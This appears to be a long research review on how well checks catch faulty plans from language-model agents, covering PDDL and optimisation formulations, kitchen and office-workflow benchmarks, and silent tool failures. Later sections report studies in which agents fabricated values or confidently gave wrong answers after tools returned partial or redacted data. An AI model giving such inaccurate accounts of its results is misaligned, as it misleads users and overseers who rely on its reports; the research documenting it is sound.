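Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that BFCL tasks largely specify in advance what the agent has to combine, whereas in tasks involving a customer, the customer's replies and changes to the database can make a plan out of date. They say this interpretation still needs testing. GPT-5.4 succeeded most often on the customer tasks when it followed an unchecked plan, which doesn't fit the interpretation well, although the differences between agents were small.

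Reviewing plans also takes extra tokens and time. With GPT-5.4 on the airline and retail tasks, Dual-Loop used 14% more tokens than ReAct, and its model calls took 46% longer. There are no separate token or time figures for BFCL and ToolSandbox, where the review was more useful.

A second experiment on the same 164 tasks gave every version of the agent the same initial plan and varied only the review. With GPT-5.4 as the reviewer and up to five versions of the plan, the TER rose by 0.6 percentage points, with an interval from −1.8 to 3.0, and the success rate didn't change. This review added about 41,000 tokens and nearly three minutes per task. With GPT-4.1 as the reviewer, the TER stayed the same but the success rate fell by 8.5 percentage points.

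In another version, the agent was told that its plan had been accepted, although no review had taken place. Its success rate fell by 7.3 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 14.0, while its TER, the executability measure, did not change. The agent may have been slower to abandon a plan it believed was approved when the customer said something unexpected, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

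## When a solver accepts a model's formulation, how often is it the right problem?

A language model can describe a task in a formal language and let a solver search for a plan, rather than writing the steps itself. The usual language for planning tasks is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL task has a domain file, which lists the possible actions with their preconditions and effects, and a problem file, which lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. The model usually receives the domain file and writes only the problem file. For tasks such as loading or scheduling, the model instead writes an optimisation program, which consists of variables to decide, constraints on them, and an objective to maximise or minimise.

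A good planner can be relied on to return only valid plans, and a good optimisation solver to report OPTIMAL only when no choice that the constraints allow has a better objective value. But these guarantees cover only the problem as written, so a loosely worded goal would still allow the refund of A17. The main risk is therefore that the model translates the task into the wrong formal problem, and the useful measure is the share of solvable formulations that state the right one.

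### A missing constraint

Consider another invented case. A van can carry 100 kg, and three parcels are waiting.

| Parcel | Contents | Weight | Delivery fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Food | 60 kg | $90 |
| Q | Books | 50 kg | $70 |
| R | Bleach | 40 kg | $50 |

The dispatcher wants the load that earns the most and says that bleach must not travel with food. P and Q together are too heavy. P and R weigh exactly 100 kg but break the rule about bleach. The best load is therefore Q and R, which earns $120.

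Let p, q and r be 1 if the parcel goes in the van and 0 if it stays behind. Suppose the model writes

maximise 90p + 70q + 50r, subject to 60p + 50q + 40r ≤ 100

and forgets the constraint p + r ≤ 1. The solver puts the food and the bleach in the van and reports OPTIMAL, with a value of $140. Nothing in the run suggests a mistake. The wrong answer even looks better than the right one, because removing a constraint only adds options and so can never make the optimum worse.

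A formulation can also be too strict. If the model adds a rule that the van takes only one parcel, the solver chooses P and reports OPTIMAL at $90. The dispatcher could use that load, but it earns $30 less than the best one.

### Planetarium and its equivalence test

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 145,918 descriptions of planning problems with a correct PDDL problem file. The problems involve stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. When GPT-4o translated such descriptions without seeing any examples, 96.1% of its files parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% stated the right problem.

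A file that is equivalent to a solvable problem is itself solvable, so the short formula for precision applies and gives 24.8 / 94.4, or about 26%. This is the precision for formulations. The precision for plans could be somewhat higher, because a plan for the wrong problem sometimes also solves the right one, for example if the model's goal includes a harmless extra requirement.

To get the 24.8% figure, Zuo and colleagues needed a way to tell whether two problem files mean the same thing. Comparing the text doesn't work, because files can name the objects differently, list the facts in another order, or leave out facts that follow from the others. Their definition assumes that both problems use the same actions. Let s₁ and s₂ be the initial states, and G₁ and G₂ the sets of all states that satisfy each goal. The problems are equivalent if some one-to-one mapping f between their facts gives

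s₂ = f(s₁) and G₂ = f(G₁)

and also maps the possible states and the actions of one problem onto those of the other. The test looks for such a mapping as follows:

1. Draw a graph of each initial state and each goal. Every object and every fact is a node, and labelled edges connect each fact to its objects.
2. Deal with the easy cases. If the numbers of objects differ or the initial states don't match, the problems are different. If the initial states and goals already match as written, the problems are equivalent.
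3. Otherwise, complete each goal by adding every fact that holds in all the goal states that the actions can reach.
4. Join each initial state to its completed goal, and look for a way of pairing the objects that makes the two joined graphs identical.

The third step is needed because a goal can imply facts that it doesn't list. Suppose there are three blocks and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. Then C must be on the table and nothing can be on A. A file that also lists those two facts has the same goal as one that omits them.

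Some requests, such as one for any tower of three blocks, don't specify which objects to use. For these, the test compares the initial states and the goals separately, so that any choice of blocks counts.

Zuo and colleagues prove that the test accepts two files exactly when they are equivalent. However, the test requires a correct file to compare against, and someone has to write the code for the third step for each domain. It therefore works for a benchmark but not for a new request whose correct formulation nobody has written.

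### Later models on the same task

Vyas, Graux and colleagues (2025), in *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs*, tested 20 models on 13,203 of Planetarium's pairs, again without examples. The best model, LLaMA-3.1-405B, wrote an equivalent problem about 32% of the time, and only 11% of the time on problems with more than 50 actions. GPT-4o-mini had the highest share of files that parsed but one of the lowest shares that were equivalent.

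Newer models have almost closed the gap on Planetarium's problems. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave three models up to three attempts at each of 60 problems. After a failed attempt, the model received feedback from a parser, a static checker, a planner, the VAL validator and a language model critic. The next table compares the final files with GPT-4o's results from 2024. Its last column divides the equivalent share by the solvable share.

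| Model | Solvable | Equivalent | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024, one attempt) | 94.4% | 24.8% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 65.0% | 26.7% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, with one example | 83.3% | 41.7% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93.2% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5, with one example | 100% | 98.3% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with or without an example | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The feedback explains little of the improvement, since 93% to 98% of first attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were already equivalent. The planner could also solve all of their final files, so solvability did not help distinguish the right files from the wrong ones.

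These results come from favourable conditions. The models received a correct domain file, and Rosa and colleagues note that much of the benchmark's text is close to the structure of the PDDL it describes. People seldom phrase requests that way.

The results are harder to interpret for PDDL 2.1, a version of the language that adds durations and numerical quantities such as energy. Planetarium's test doesn't cover it, so Rosa and colleagues checked whether each file matched the reference apart from the names and order of its contents. The automatic checks and the critic accepted 93% to 100% of the final files from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, but only 7% to 25% matched. The share of correct translations may be higher, because harmless differences also fail this comparison. When Opus 4.7 had no example, all of its files for the Planetarium problems were equivalent to the reference, but only 77% matched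 in this strict sense.

But some of the differences are real mistakes. In one description, a rover had to collect a soil sample, send back the data and recharge as few times as possible. GPT-4.1-mini's file included a counter for recharges but no instruction to minimise it, so a planner could return a valid plan with needless recharging.

The critic accepted this file, although it was meant to catch such omissions. Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 of GPT-4.1-mini's files by hand and found that the critic, also GPT-4.1-mini, had judged 13 correctly. Of the 12 files it accepted, 9 were faithful to the description, but so were 8 of the 12 it rejected. In this small sample, the critic's approval was hardly any evidence of a faithful translation.

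### Programs that the solver reports as optimal

For optimisation programs, the nearest equivalent of "the planner found a plan" is the solver status OPTIMAL. In *Right Answers, Costly Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably that status indicates a correct answer on 561 tasks, including production, routing and packing. Each language model wrote a program for Gurobi, a commercial solver, and Li and colleagues compared the resulting objective value with a verified answer.

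| Models | Programs | Reported OPTIMAL | Wrong value despite OPTIMAL | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 general-purpose models together | 6,171 | 4,602 | 338 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (best of the 11) | 561 | 522 | 10 | 98% |
| Qwen 3 32B (worst of the 11) | 561 | 369 | 56 | 85% |
| 5 models fine-tuned for optimisation | 2,805 | 458 | 166 | 64% |

Of the OPTIMAL results from the fine-tuned models, 36.2% were wrong, compared with 7.3% for the general-purpose models. The gap arose because only 10% of the fine-tuned models' programs were correct, against 69% for the general-purpose models. With so few correct programs, even a small number of silent failures, where a wrong program still returns OPTIMAL, made up a large share of the OPTIMAL results. The fine-tuned models' failures were less likely to be silent, with 7% returning OPTIMAL compared with 18% for the general-purpose models. Most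 of their programs crashed, broke the solver's rules or ran out of time or memory.

Precision also varied by task type. Five tasks suited column generation, a method that adds variables to the program as the solver needs them. The general-purpose models made 55 attempts at these tasks, and 41 ended with the status OPTIMAL, but only 15 of those 41 had the right value. Ranking models by their number of OPTIMAL results can give the wrong order. Claude Opus 4.6 had more OPTIMAL results than GPT-5.5 (478 vs. 470) but fewer correct answers (442 vs. 447).

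### Formulations that allow too much or too little

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, looked for the causes of such failures in 100 combinatorial problems, such as scheduling drivers or filling in number puzzles. Three models wrote programs in three ways: with the whole search in Python, with Python calls to the OR-Tools solver, or in MiniZinc, a modelling language that passed the problem to the same solver. A separate verifier checked each answer. The table shows the share of returned answers that were correct and, in brackets, the share of all instances solved correctly.

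| Form of the program | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python only | 60.9% (29.1%) | 81.2% (63.4%) | 85.6% (60.6%) |
| Python with OR-Tools | 83.9% (43.9%) | 89.3% (70.2%) | 87.8% (71.6%) |
| MiniZinc with OR-Tools | 88.8% (30.0%) | 92.4% (52.2%) | 92.5% (54.4%) |

Answers from MiniZinc were the most likely to be right, but the models got fewer answers with it. MiniZinc checks types and structure before the solver starts, which removes some faulty formulations. The models also seemed less fluent in MiniZinc than in Python.

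Wang, Song and colleagues describe errors by comparing the answers that the task allows with the answers that the model's formulation allows. A formulation can be too strict, too loose, or both. If it is too strict, it excludes some answers that the task allows, and the solver may return a usable but inferior answer, like the van with one parcel, or find no answer at all. If it is too loose, it allows answers that the task forbids, and the solver may return one of them, like the van with food and bleach.

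They then examined 750 answers from OR-Tools programs that the verifier had found to be impossible under the real rules. They traced every one to the translation rather than the solver, and sorted the causes into four groups:

| Mistake | Share of cases | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a rule from a long description | 38% | Allows too much |
| Returning the answer in a form that the verifier interprets differently | 36% | Mismatch in the output |
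| Using the standard model of a familiar problem | 16% | Allows too little, in the main example |
| Misreading a special value in the data | 10% | Allows too little, in the main example |

A dropped rule is the hardest error to notice because the formulation is still consistent, the solver reports OPTIMAL, and there is no error message to prompt a repair.

In the example of a familiar model, a buyer has to collect goods from several cities and may skip cities, but GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 both required a tour of every city, as in the travelling salesman problem. In the example of a special value, a fuel cost of 0 in a route-finding problem meant a free move. GPT-5.3-Codex treated 0 as "no connection", which banned every free move.

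A formulation whose only fault is being too strict shouldn't produce an impossible answer, so some of these programs probably had other faults. Wang, Song and colleagues report that the programs for the buyer's problem also failed to link purchases properly to the route.

The output mismatches are less clearly the models' fault. In a problem about kidney exchanges, all three models marked an unmatched patient as exchanging with themselves. The verifier rejected this, but the problem description hadn't fully specified the format. If we excuse such cases, the precision of the solver-based programs is higher than the table suggests.

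In the same audit, all three models gave wrong answers to five of the twelve problems. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a formulation is right, especially if the description resembles that of a better-known problem.

Asking for a faster program can introduce new errors. With a prompt that encouraged efficient search, the precision of DeepSeek-V3.2's OR-Tools programs fell from 83.9% to 67.8%, while the figures for the other two models changed by less than one percentage point. But even a strong model, GPT-5.3-Codex, made such an error in a production task. It capped the surplus of each item without proving that an optimal plan would stay within the cap. The cap excluded the true optimum on some instances, and the share of instances solved correctly fell from 100% to 43%.

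### When even the objective value matches

Li and colleagues counted a program as correct if it returned the right objective value. This is a much better test than the solver's status, but a wrong formulation can still pass it. If the model had misread the van's limit as 95 kg, the solver would still have chosen Q and R for $120, and the mistake would have affected the answer only with other parcels.

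*ORGEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives three examples of a wrong formulation producing the right answer. In one, a car factory makes sedans, which take one hour of labour each, and SUVs, which take two. The model has added a false rule that the factory can make at most 40 cars. Suppose a sedan earns $30 and an SUV $70. (The published example has $50 for an SUV, but the right and wrong formulations would then give different answers even with 80 hours of labour.) With 80 hours, both formulations recommend 40 SUVs, for $2,800. With 200 hours, the right one recommends 100 SUVs, for $7,000, while the wrong one still recommends 40.

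In another example, a planner has to choose facilities that cover all of the demand within a budget. Any choice that does so is acceptable, so the program minimises 0. The wrong formulation requires the facilities to cover only half of the demand at each location. Both programs return 0, even if the wrong one leaves customers without service.

In the last example, the factory has 10 hours of labour but must make at least 20 sedans, which is impossible. The wrong formulation requires 5 sedans and 7 SUVs, which would take 19 hours. The solver reports both this and the correct formulation as infeasible, so comparing the results shows no difference.

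Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested how much the choice of data matters by running models' formulations and the reference formulations on five random data sets. For more than 60% of the formulations, the comparison failed because some of the data made the problem infeasible. Of the remaining pairs, 5.89% matched on some data sets but not on others, so a test with a single data set could have passed a wrong formulation.

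*ORGEval* avoids this by comparing the structure of the formulations instead of their results. By that measure, the best two of eight models were right 54.8% of the time, although only 2.3% of their programs failed to compile. The comparison rejects some harmless rewrites, such as adding an auxiliary variable, so the true share of usable formulations may be higher. Checking for a matching value has the opposite bias, because it can accept a wrong formulation that produces the right value. Li and colleagues' 93% precision for general-purpose models is therefore an upper limit on how often an OPTIMAL program encoded the right problem.

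## How can every step be valid and the whole be wrong?

A latent failure is a fault that spoils the result without violating a precondition or stopping a step. The refund of A17 is an example. The term comes from safety engineering. *SIMMER*, the kitchen benchmark of June 2026, contrasts it with an immediate failure, which blocks a step and so gives the agent something to react to.

A checker misses a latent failure because it lacks information. It may have no rule requiring the skipped step, no field for something an action changes, no test of the actions' combined effect, or no way to distinguish false values from true ones. To catch such failures, a developer has to know which of these is missing, because adding a field to the state record, for example, won't catch a skipped step.

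### Steps that no rule requires

*SIMMER* uses the example of a cake plan that leaves out the baking powder. A robot can still mix the other ingredients, because mixing requires only that they are in the bowl. It can still bake the mixture, because baking requires only a hot oven. The robot can complete every step in the plan, but the cake will not rise.

To catch this mistake, the checker needs a fuller goal, such as a list of everything the finished cake must contain. A more detailed state record would not help. The record may already show that the baking powder is still in the pantry, but that is a mistake only if the recipe includes baking powder.

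Plans also leave out steps that should follow the main task. Once the food is on the table, no later step depends on the stove, so no precondition fails if the stove is still on. This omission is easier to catch than missing baking powder, because a single rule that all appliances must be off at the end covers every recipe, while baking powder needs a separate rule for each recipe that uses it.

### Changes outside the state record

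In one of GPT-5.4's plans in *SIMMER*, the robot picks up raw bacon and puts it in a pan in steps 14 to 16. It cooks the bacon and then the egg. Without washing its hands, it picks up the bread in step 46 and handles the parmesan in step 53. It also leaves the stove on.

To pick something up, the robot needs empty hands and an object it can hold. Both conditions are met when it picks up the bread. An ordinary state record shows where the bread is and what the robot is holding, but not whether its hands have touched raw meat. The plan would therefore pass an executability check even though it spreads bacteria to food that won't be cooked.

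Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World of Workflows*, describe a similar problem in office software. Their test environment runs on ServiceNow, a platform for managing company equipment, staff requests and other records. It has 55 active workflows, which are programs that start automatically when certain data changes. In one example, an agent has to give an employee two more pieces of equipment, D and E, without exceeding the employee's security clearance:

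1. The employee already has three items and enough clearance for both D and E.
2. The agent assigns D. The employee now has more than three items, which triggers a workflow that lowers their clearance by one level.
3. The lower clearance triggers a second workflow, which removes any equipment above the new level.
4. The agent assigns E, which was within the employee's clearance at the start but is now above it.

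The agent receives a success message for each assignment. The messages contain no information about the clearance or the removed equipment, so they give the agent no sign that it has broken the rule.

### SIMMER's two-phase executor

*SIMMER* tests how often such failures occur in a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects. Its developers collected recipes from wikiHow and Instructables, used GPT-5.4 to extract the actions and objects, and corrected the results by hand. They then wrote the preconditions, effects and properties needed for two recipes. GPT-5.4 drafted the rest from these examples, and the developers reviewed its drafts.

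There are 100 cooking tasks, which involve about 27 actions and 32 objects on average. The model receives a description of the kitchen, including every action's preconditions and effects, and writes a complete plan. A program called the executor then tests the plan in two phases:

1. It simulates the plan one step at a time. It logs any failed precondition as an immediate failure and continues. It also tracks how contamination spreads from raw meat and unwashed vegetables to the things they touch.
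2. After the last step, it inspects the final state for contaminated, uncooked or unwashed food and for appliances that are still on. It logs each of these as a latent failure.

The executor evaluates contamination only at the end because a later step may make it harmless. If the robot cuts raw chicken and then vegetables on the same board, the vegetables are dangerous in a salad but fine in a stew. A precondition that banned reusing the board would reject both plans.

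The second phase does not test whether the dish contains the right ingredients, so the cake without baking powder would pass. The benchmark may miss other flawed plans for the same reason.

The table shows how many of each model's 100 plans had each kind of failure. An irreversible failure is a latent failure that no later step could repair, such as contaminated salad. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

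| Model | Immediate failure | Latent failure | Irreversible failure | No immediate failure | No failure at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74 | 56 | 24 | 26 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66 | 32 | 20 | 34 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85 | 29 | 28 | 15 | 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 52 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96 | 48 | 36 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 46 | 34 | 1 | 1 |

Depending on the model, 29% to 56% of plans had a latent failure. Many of these plans also had immediate failures, so an executability check would have rejected them. Of the 600 plans, 81 had no immediate failure, and 43 of those had no latent failure either. An executability check on the 600 plans would therefore have a precision of at most 53%, and lower if some of the 43 had faults that the executor does not test for.

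The check would still be useful here, since it would reject 519 plans that could not run. But about half of the remaining 81 would result in contaminated food or a stove left on.

When the developers sorted the latent failures by cause, the most common was that the model lost track of how contamination spreads. Models also skipped steps that recipes take for granted, such as washing a dirty egg before cracking it, and neglected things like the stove once the dish was ready. Two people who sorted the failures independently agreed fairly well, but they sometimes disagreed about whether a failure came from losing track of contamination or from skipping a step.

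### Feedback that prevents only immediate failures

The developers also ran GPT-5.4 with ReAct and a similar method, Inner Monologue, giving it an update on the state of the kitchen after every step. The next table compares these runs with the plans GPT-5.4 wrote without feedback.

| Method | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan | Plans with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan, no feedback | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
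| Inner Monologue | 0.28 | 1.91 | 15% |
| ReAct | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |

With ReAct, immediate failures almost disappeared, but latent failures rose by more than three quarters. Runs averaged 0.06 immediate failures, or about six in 100 runs, so at least 94 runs had none. Only ten runs had no failure of any kind. An executability check would therefore have a precision of about 11% at most, compared with 50% for the plans written without feedback. The share of good plans hardly changed, but many more bad plans would pass the check.

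*SIMMER* attributes the rise in latent failures to the extra actions the agent takes while correcting its mistakes, because each one is another chance to spread contamination. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, but it does rule out one alternative, that the plans written without feedback stopped too early to do any harm. The executor continues after a failed precondition, so it checked those plans to the end as well.

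A further experiment tested whether the model would avoid latent failures if it kept better track of the kitchen. The developers wrote a prompt that tells the model to simulate each step internally before writing it down. One part of the prompt covers the state, such as what the robot is holding and which containers are open, and the other covers hazards, such as using one cutting board for raw meat and vegetables. They tested the parts separately and together.

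| Instruction to GPT-5.4 | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.75 | 1.11 |
| Track the state | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| Check for hazards | 1.57 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.47 | 0.34 |

Tracking the state prevented most immediate failures but did not reduce latent ones. An accurate record of the kitchen's state shows that the robot has handled bacon and is about to pick up bread, but the model still has to infer why that is a problem.

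With both instructions, 54% of GPT-5.4's plans had no failure, up from 13%. This result probably overstates how well the model would handle unfamiliar hazards, because the prompt names several of the faults the executor checks for. The developers also gave GPT-5.4 a higher reasoning setting for the full prompt than for the original plans, which may explain part of the improvement.

### The cost of a richer record

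One could reply that these failures are latent only because the state record is too simple. If a developer adds a field for contamination and a rule against serving contaminated food, an ordinary program can detect the fault in GPT-5.4's plan. *SIMMER* does this, and it can check a written plan before anyone starts cooking.

The reply is correct for hazards somebody has anticipated. But a developer has to add both the field and the rule, and start again for each new kind of environment. SIMMER's developers reviewed definitions for 262 objects to cover home cooking, and those definitions would be of little use in a warehouse. SIMMER's final inspection also covers only a few kinds of fault.

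In working software, the information an agent needs may exist but be expensive to use. Gupta and colleagues tested agents on 50 tasks averaging 13 steps. In one version, agents received only the tools' responses. In the other, they also received a log of every database change, including those made by hidden workflows. The table shows how often agents reached the goal without breaking a rule, and the average cost per task.

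| Model | Success, responses only | Success, with logs | Cost, responses only | Cost, with logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2% | 14% | $0.14 | $0.41 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6% | 16% | $0.41 | $0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 30% | $1.79 | $3.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8% | 14% | $3.08 | $5.00 |

The logs helped every model but raised the cost of a task by 56% to 193%, partly because they are long. In one published example, a single action produced 88 log entries across four tables. Companies may also be unable to provide such logs, because recording every change slows the system and reading the logs often requires special access rights.

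Even with the logs, agents broke many rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the goal in 29 of the 50 tasks but broke a rule in 14 of those 29. Without the logs, it reached the goal in 16 tasks and broke a rule in 14. A log entry appears only after a change, so it can help an agent repair the damage or avoid the next mistake, but it can't prevent the first one.

A checker could prevent the first mistake by simulating the workflows in advance, but it would need their rules, which the agents in this environment had no access to. When Gupta and colleagues asked models to predict the database changes an action would cause, none reached 30% accuracy.

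### Effects that conflict only in combination

Each step in a plan may be acceptable when the total is not. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe an agent that has to book a trip for no more than €1,500. To save time, it books a flight for €900 and a hotel for €700 in parallel. Events then unfold as follows:

1. Both bookings succeed. Each price is within the budget.
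2. The total is €1,600, so the agent abandons the trip.
3. It cancels the hotel.
4. It tries to cancel the flight, but the ticket is non-refundable.

The customer has now paid €900 for a flight and has nowhere to stay. Trofimov and Novikov say an effect *survives* if it happened and no later action neutralized it. An abandoned workflow should leave no surviving effects, but in this one the ticket purchase survives.

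A checker that tests each booking separately cannot detect the conflict. One that simulates the bookings in sequence could detect it if it knew both prices and had a rule about the total. Without the prices, booking one item at a time might not help either, because the agent would find out that the remaining €600 doesn't cover the hotel only after it had paid for the flight.

Booking the hotel first would be safer, because the agent could cancel it after finding that the remaining €800 would not cover the flight. But to choose this order, the agent has to know in advance which booking it can undo. Trofimov and Novikov suggest that tools could offer a price quote or a temporary reservation, so an agent can work out the total before it commits to anything.

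The surviving ticket is one of eight patterns in the catalogue. Three others occur when the agent can't tell whether a call took effect. If a payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, the agent may pay again. If the payment doesn't go through, the agent may continue as if it had, or refund money that nobody paid.

Two more patterns come from acting before a workflow's outcome is settled. For example, an agent may send a job offer before the company has approved it, or send invitations naming a meeting room that another part of the plan later gives up. The last two patterns involve other parties, as when two agents publish incompatible versions of the same file, or a supplier acts on an offer before the buyer withdraws it. The catalogue doesn't cover plain mistakes such as booking a flight to the wrong city.

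A tool-consistency check could help with such cases only if tool descriptions included what happens when a caller repeats or cancels an action. The Model Context Protocol has four optional hints, which indicate whether a tool only reads data, may destroy something, can safely repeat a call, and interacts with the outside world. There is no standard way to specify that a caller can cancel a booking, or what the cancellation would cost.

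Developers also make limited use of the existing hints. Trofimov and Novikov examined the declarations of 98,291 tools on public servers and found that 26% had no hints. Only 12.9% had a meaningful value for the hint about destructive actions, which doesn't apply to tools that only read data. A developer can still put the refund terms in a tool's description or add a special field for them, but then a checker needs a separate rule for each tool.

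### Well-formed results that are wrong

A plan can also go wrong because a tool returns false or misleading information in the expected format. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a clear case in a commercial service that searches for people by job. They searched for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees and varied how they wrote the two arguments. All four calls below returned a success code and no error message.

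| Seniority | Number of employees | Results |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | left out | 160,884 |

Only the first call got the intended result. The service uses the code "vp" for vice presidents and requires a comma between the two ends of a range. It doesn't recognize "vice_president", so the second call returned no one. An agent could easily report that these companies have no vice presidents.

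The third call's failure is harder to notice. The service ignored the company-size range because it contained a hyphen, and returned the same number of people as it did with no range. Most of them worked at companies outside the requested range. An agent could pass this list to its next step without an error, since the list has the right format and contains real people.

All four calls fit the schema because it only requires each argument to be a string. No rule that a program can test specifies the correct codes and format. Li and colleagues tested how much this matters by slightly altering valid calls to services from 27 companies. They left out cases where the service understood the altered value correctly. All 111 altered calls produced an error when the schema contained a testable rule for the argument, but 44 of 61 failed without an error when the rule was only in the written description.

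Of the 111 errors, 110 came from a program that checked calls against their schemas before the calls reached the services. A schema check is therefore very effective at enforcing the rules in a schema, but few schemas contain such rules. In a public collection of 2,501 interface descriptions, only 15.2% of arguments had a rule that a program could test.

The services in this study were not a random sample, and Li and colleagues are affiliated with the company whose platform they used to call the services. But *Outcome Monitors* (2026) also reports errors inside responses marked as successful, in recorded traffic from real tools rather than in deliberate tests.

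Some of these errors have a simple fix. The description of one argument gave only one example of an accepted value, and 12 models chose an unaccepted value in all 88 attempts. When Li and colleagues added the accepted values to the schema, the models made no such mistakes in 89 attempts.

An incomplete list of options in a tool's description can cause a different mistake. One car search tool listed the possible conditions as "used or new", although the service also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked to find certified pre-owned cars, models searched for used ones in all 23 attempts. The service returned 21 plausible cars, and nothing in the call or the response showed that the user had wanted something narrower. Li and colleagues point out that no purely mechanical check can detect this mistake.

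Information can also get lost between a database and the agent. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, examined 15 scientific databases that agents can reach through ToolUniverse, a platform for connecting AI systems to research tools. They confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases. Of the 91 failures, 52 arose in the databases' programming interfaces and 25 in the ToolUniverse code that connects to them.

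For instance, one search returned at most 1,000 records from a database of more than 61,000, and an agent could mistake these for the complete set. In another case, the agent received a score of 500 and interpreted it as a count. The score was −10 × log₁₀(q), where q measures how likely a finding is to be a false alarm, so 500 means q is 10⁻⁵⁰. Singh and colleagues chose test cases where the documentation already suggested a problem, so 91 out of 198 is not an estimate of how often tools fail in general.

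### How often agents notice

An agent might catch an error that a check misses by noticing that a result looks wrong. Kraishan (2026) tested this in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* with 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Six models did the tasks, and a program inserted at most one fault into each run. Some faults produced an error message because a tool timed out, was unavailable or rejected an argument. Others were silent, meaning the tool returned a value of the right type, but the program had changed a number by 20% to 60%, removed an item from a list or replaced a field.

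Of the 1,920 runs, Kraishan kept the 1,694 in which the planned fault occurred. Another language model then judged whether the agent had treated the tool's response as a problem.

| What happened | Agent treated the response as a problem |
|---|---|
| Fault with an error message | 91.3% |
| Silent fault | 58.8% |
| No fault, and the call succeeded | 26.8% |

Agents sometimes report problems that don't exist, so the last row serves as a baseline. The rate for silent faults was 32 percentage points above it, compared with 64.5 points for faults with an error message. The judge's labels agreed with a person's on 86% of a sample, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is large.

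Silent faults seemed to do little damage to the final state. Kraishan compared each run with a fault-free run by the same model on the same task. After a silent fault, the two runs ended in the same state 60.4% of the time, compared with 63.3% for two fault-free runs. But this test covers only the state of the environment. If an agent reads a false account balance and tells it to the customer, the database is still correct, so a final-state test would pass the run.

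In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) graded the answers four agents gave in 2,100 runs, using 30 tasks and nine kinds of fault. In 17.3% of the runs, the agent confidently gave a wrong or unsupported answer. The rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. It rose to 38.3% when the tool returned incomplete data that looked normal.

In one case, an agent had to calculate total revenue, but the tool returned only half of the rows. The agent added them correctly and reported $32,000 as the total across all rows, when the true total was $48,750. Every number in the calculation came from a successful tool response, so a provenance check would have accepted them all. A monitor that compares answers with tool results can miss the error for the same reason.

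Kaynar and colleagues confirmed that the content of the tool's response affected how often agents gave wrong or unsupported answers. They caused a fault at the same point in each task but varied what the tool returned. Agents gave such answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, compared with 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable.

In Kraishan's study, reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. But in Kaynar and colleagues' study, preventing agents from writing out their reasoning raised the rate of wrong or unsupported answers from 17.3% to 25.6%. These findings are compatible because Kraishan compared differently trained or configured models, whereas Kaynar and colleagues compared the same models with and without written reasoning.

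Telling models to be careful has also had mixed results. Kraishan told one pair of models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected, and they noticed no more faults than without the instruction. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report missing data and never invent a value. This helped when the tool returned an error, but not when it returned partial data.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 questions that it could answer only with a tool, and made sure the tool never returned a usable value. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model invented a value, passed on the unusable one as if it were real, or made up a reason for not answering. None of the model's answers were dishonest when the tool's response was marked as an error, but 45.3% were when the response was marked "ok" and the value was redacted.

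They then required the model to write either "OK" or "FAILED" as the retrieval status before each answer. Across all the kinds of failure they tested, dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. This probably worked better than the other instructions because most of the bad results were visibly unusable, such as a redacted value or an empty response. Partial data, such as half of a revenue table, is harder to recognize as a failure. Because no tool in the experiment returned usable data, the result doesn't show how often the status line would make a model reject a usable tool response.

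## What happens when the checks choose plans or reward a model?

Besides evaluating finished plans, a check can determine which plan a user gets or what a model learns. A program can keep asking a model for plans until one passes, and a developer can train a model on plans that passed or reward it for writing them.

### Sampling until a plan passes

Suppose that 30% of a model's plans for a task are correct and 60% pass the check, including all the correct ones. A program draws plans independently, one at a time, and returns the first that passes. Let c be P(correct) and v be P(pass). For the program to return a correct plan on draw k, the first k − 1 plans must fail, which has probability (1 − v)^(k−1), and the next plan must be correct, which has probability c. Adding this up over all possible draws gives

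c + (1 − v)c + (1 − v)²c + … = c / v

With these numbers, the result is 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%. This equals the check's precision because the program picks each plan it returns at random from those that passed.

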